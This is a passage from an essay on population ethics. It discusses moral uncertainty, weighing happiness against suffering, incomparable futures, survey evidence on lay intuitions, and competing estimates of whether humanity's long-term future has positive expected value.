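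Greaves and Ord prefer to treat moral uncertainty like any other kind. We multiply the value each theory gives an option by our credence in that theory (how likely we think it is to be true) and add up the results. This gives more influence to theories on which more is at stake. On the average view, a huge population with welfare of +0.1 per life is worth no more than a small one at the same level, but on the total view its value grows with every extra life. They show that when populations are large enough, the total view or a critical-level view decides the result, even for someone who thinks those views are probably false.

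In a hell future, the critical-level view could have more influence than the total view. If a trillion workers each have welfare of +0.1 and the critical level is 1, their future is worth +100 billion on the total view and −900 billion on the critical-level view. If we consider only these two theories, we should prefer the empty future when our credence in the critical-level view is above 10%.

All this assumes that we can measure the theories' values on a common scale. Greaves and Ord give an example of how much depends on this. World A has four people with an average welfare of 50, and world B has sixteen with an average of 25. The average view favours A by 25, and the total view favours B by 200, so B has the higher expected value if we give the views equal credence. But if we multiply all the average view's values by a million, it still ranks worlds the same way, and A then has a far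 higher expected value than B.

We can see the same problem in the hall. Say each worker's life contains 5.1 units of happiness and 5 of suffering, so that it counts as +0.1 on the total view and as −5 for a negative utilitarian. Both theories agree that suffering is bad, so it seems natural to give a unit of it the same weight on each. If q is our credence in negative utilitarianism and the rest goes to the total view, the workers' future is better than an empty one only if

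0.1(1 − q) − 5q > 0

which means that q has to be below about 2%. Someone who is 97% sure of the total view should still prefer the empty future.

Other methods ignore what the theories agree about and rescale them so that each has a similar spread of values across the options. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) discusses one called variance voting. If we applied it to just these two futures, the theories would have equal stakes, and the populated future would rank higher as long as our credence in negative utilitarianism was below 50%. The person who is 97% sure of the total view would then reverse her ranking without learning anything new about the workers or changing her mind about ethics.

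If a theory holds that no amount of good can make up for one tortured life, changing the scale doesn't help much. If we treat such a life as infinitely bad, even the slightest credence in that theory outweighs everything else. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. Some people will take it as a reason to reject averaging across theories. Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with readers who react this way to the dominance of the total view.

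### When neither future is better

Sometimes there may be no answer, because two futures can be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good.

For example, suppose there is no exact rate at which happiness makes up for suffering. Any rate from one to five units of happiness per unit of suffering is acceptable, and one future is better than another only if it has more net welfare at every acceptable rate. Future B, from the earlier comparison of rules, has 20,000 units of welfare above zero and 5,000 below. It is better than an empty future at one for one but worse at five for one, so on this view it is neither better nor worse overall.

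The small-improvement test shows that the two futures aren't equally good either. If we raise the total for the good lives in B from 20,000 to 21,000, the improved future is definitely better than B. If B and the empty future were equally good, the improved future would also have to be better than the empty one. It isn't, because at five for one, 21,000 isn't enough to make up for 5,000 units of suffering.

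The test is less conclusive when we apply it to our own judgements. If a small improvement doesn't settle a hard choice, the options may be incomparable, or one may be better and we can't tell which. More evidence or argument could help if the problem is ignorance, but not if there is no exact rate to discover.

Incomparability still leaves many pairs that we can rank:

- If every life in a future is below zero, it is worse than an empty future at any rate.
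- If a future has more than 25,000 units of welfare above zero and 5,000 below, it is better than an empty future at every rate in the range.
- If two hell futures contain the same workers, and one of them has less pain and no less happiness, it is better, even if we can't rank either against an empty future.

We can also combine incomparability with uncertainty about the workers. With a good life at +1 and a bad one at −10, the populated future had the higher expected value only if the workers' lives were more than 91% likely to be good. If suffering counts five times as much, that threshold rises to about 98% (50/51). If we can't rule out either weighting, the empty future is better below 91%, the populated future is better above 98%, and neither is better in between. We may then have good reason to relieve pain in the hall but no reason to prefer either the hall or an empty world.

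### What people judge

Philosophers don't agree on how to weigh happiness against suffering, but psychologists have studied how laypeople do it. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. On average, participants thought that a population needs more happy people than unhappy ones to be good overall. But they also thought it good to create new happy people and bad to create new unhappy ones, so they didn't accept the procreation asymmetry.

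Earlier evidence that people put extra weight on suffering came from a very small pilot study described by Caviola and colleagues. Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman asked 14 people whether they would press a button that gave one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. All refused. When asked how many minutes of pleasure would change their minds, the lowest answer was 800. When asked instead how many people would each have to get a minute of pleasure, 13 of the 14 said that no number would be enough. But someone might refuse because she doesn't want to be the one who causes pain, so we can't infer from her answer how she would rank two futures that she had no part in bringing about.

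The extra weight on suffering could make a large difference. *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* applies the asymmetry from the 2022 experiments to people's ratings of their own lives in the World Happiness Report and finds that the world's total welfare becomes negative, though this depends on where the zero point lies on the report's scale. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* uses the same experiments to argue that ordinary people's views support prioritizing the prevention of worst-case outcomes. The Center campaigns for that priority, but it describes the asymmetry in the experiments as weak.

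These judgements may be unreliable when applied to the workers in the hall. People who read about an unhappy life probably imagine an unhappy human, with human fears and a human body. They may be reluctant to accept suffering in exchange for happiness because our worst pains are stronger than our best pleasures, which might not be true of an engineered mind. Respondents also have no experience of lives that run as thousands of near-identical copies. So the surveys may be some evidence of the right rate for people like us, but applying that rate to minds with a different range of feelings is risky.

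### Estimates of the future's value

Brauner and Grosse-Holz concluded that humanity's future has positive expected value, averaged over all the forms it might take. They think our descendants will probably have values that we would endorse after reflection, and the technology to act on them. Because people mostly want others to do well, they argue, greater power should lead to more happiness than suffering. They expect factory farming to end, or at least become less cruel, as people come to care more about animals. They add that human survival has some advantages even for someone mainly concerned about suffering, since our descendants might relieve suffering elsewhere or settle parts of space that worse civilisations would otherwise take.

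Anthis is much less optimistic. He scored about two dozen arguments for and against a good future, then combined the scores in several ways, using his own estimates and other people's. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40%, weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive. These percentages show how much the answer depends on the method, not how likely each future is, and he warns readers not to trust them much.

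He and Brauner and Grosse-Holz disagree about several things:

- Intentions. Anthis agrees that people often want good things, but they also want power, status and revenge, and companies and governments develop aims that nobody in them intended.
- Animals. To Brauner and Grosse-Holz, factory farming is a problem that moral progress will probably solve. To Anthis, it is also evidence of how humans treat beings that have no power, and he expects many future minds to be small, strange and powerless.
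- The range of evidence. Anthis thinks Brauner and Grosse-Holz concentrate on a few arguments and neglect others, such as the possibility that someone will create suffering minds in order to threaten a rival.

Anthis's worry about power bears on adapted minds. He distinguishes moral patients, whose lives can go well or badly, from agents, who can protect their own interests. If most minds in the future are both, they can leave when life becomes unbearable, so we have some reason to think that those who stay are doing well. We can infer very little from their staying if most of them are only patients and can't leave, as in the hall.

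Someone unsure how to rank these futures might want humanity to survive so that wiser descendants can decide later whether to continue. Anthis thinks this reasoning is circular if the worry is that our descendants will choose badly. He also doubts that they would have an easy way to stop, especially after spreading through space. But he thinks the argument is stronger if people alive today will still be the ones making the important choices.

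Anthis would put less effort into reducing the risk of extinction and more into making the future better for those who live in it. Improving the future can add much more expected value than preventing extinction. Suppose we have an 80% chance of surviving, the future would be 10% as good as the best possible one if we survive, and extinction counts as 0. The expected value of the future is then 80% of 10%, or 8% of the best possible. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, while making the future as good as possible if we survive would raise it to 80%.

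That calculation gives survival a small positive value, but the same formula also applies if the future is bad. If a surviving future would on average be worth −10% of the best one, making survival certain would lower the expected value from −8% to −10%. Improving the future would still be worth just as much effort, and any improvement would weaken the case for preferring an empty world.
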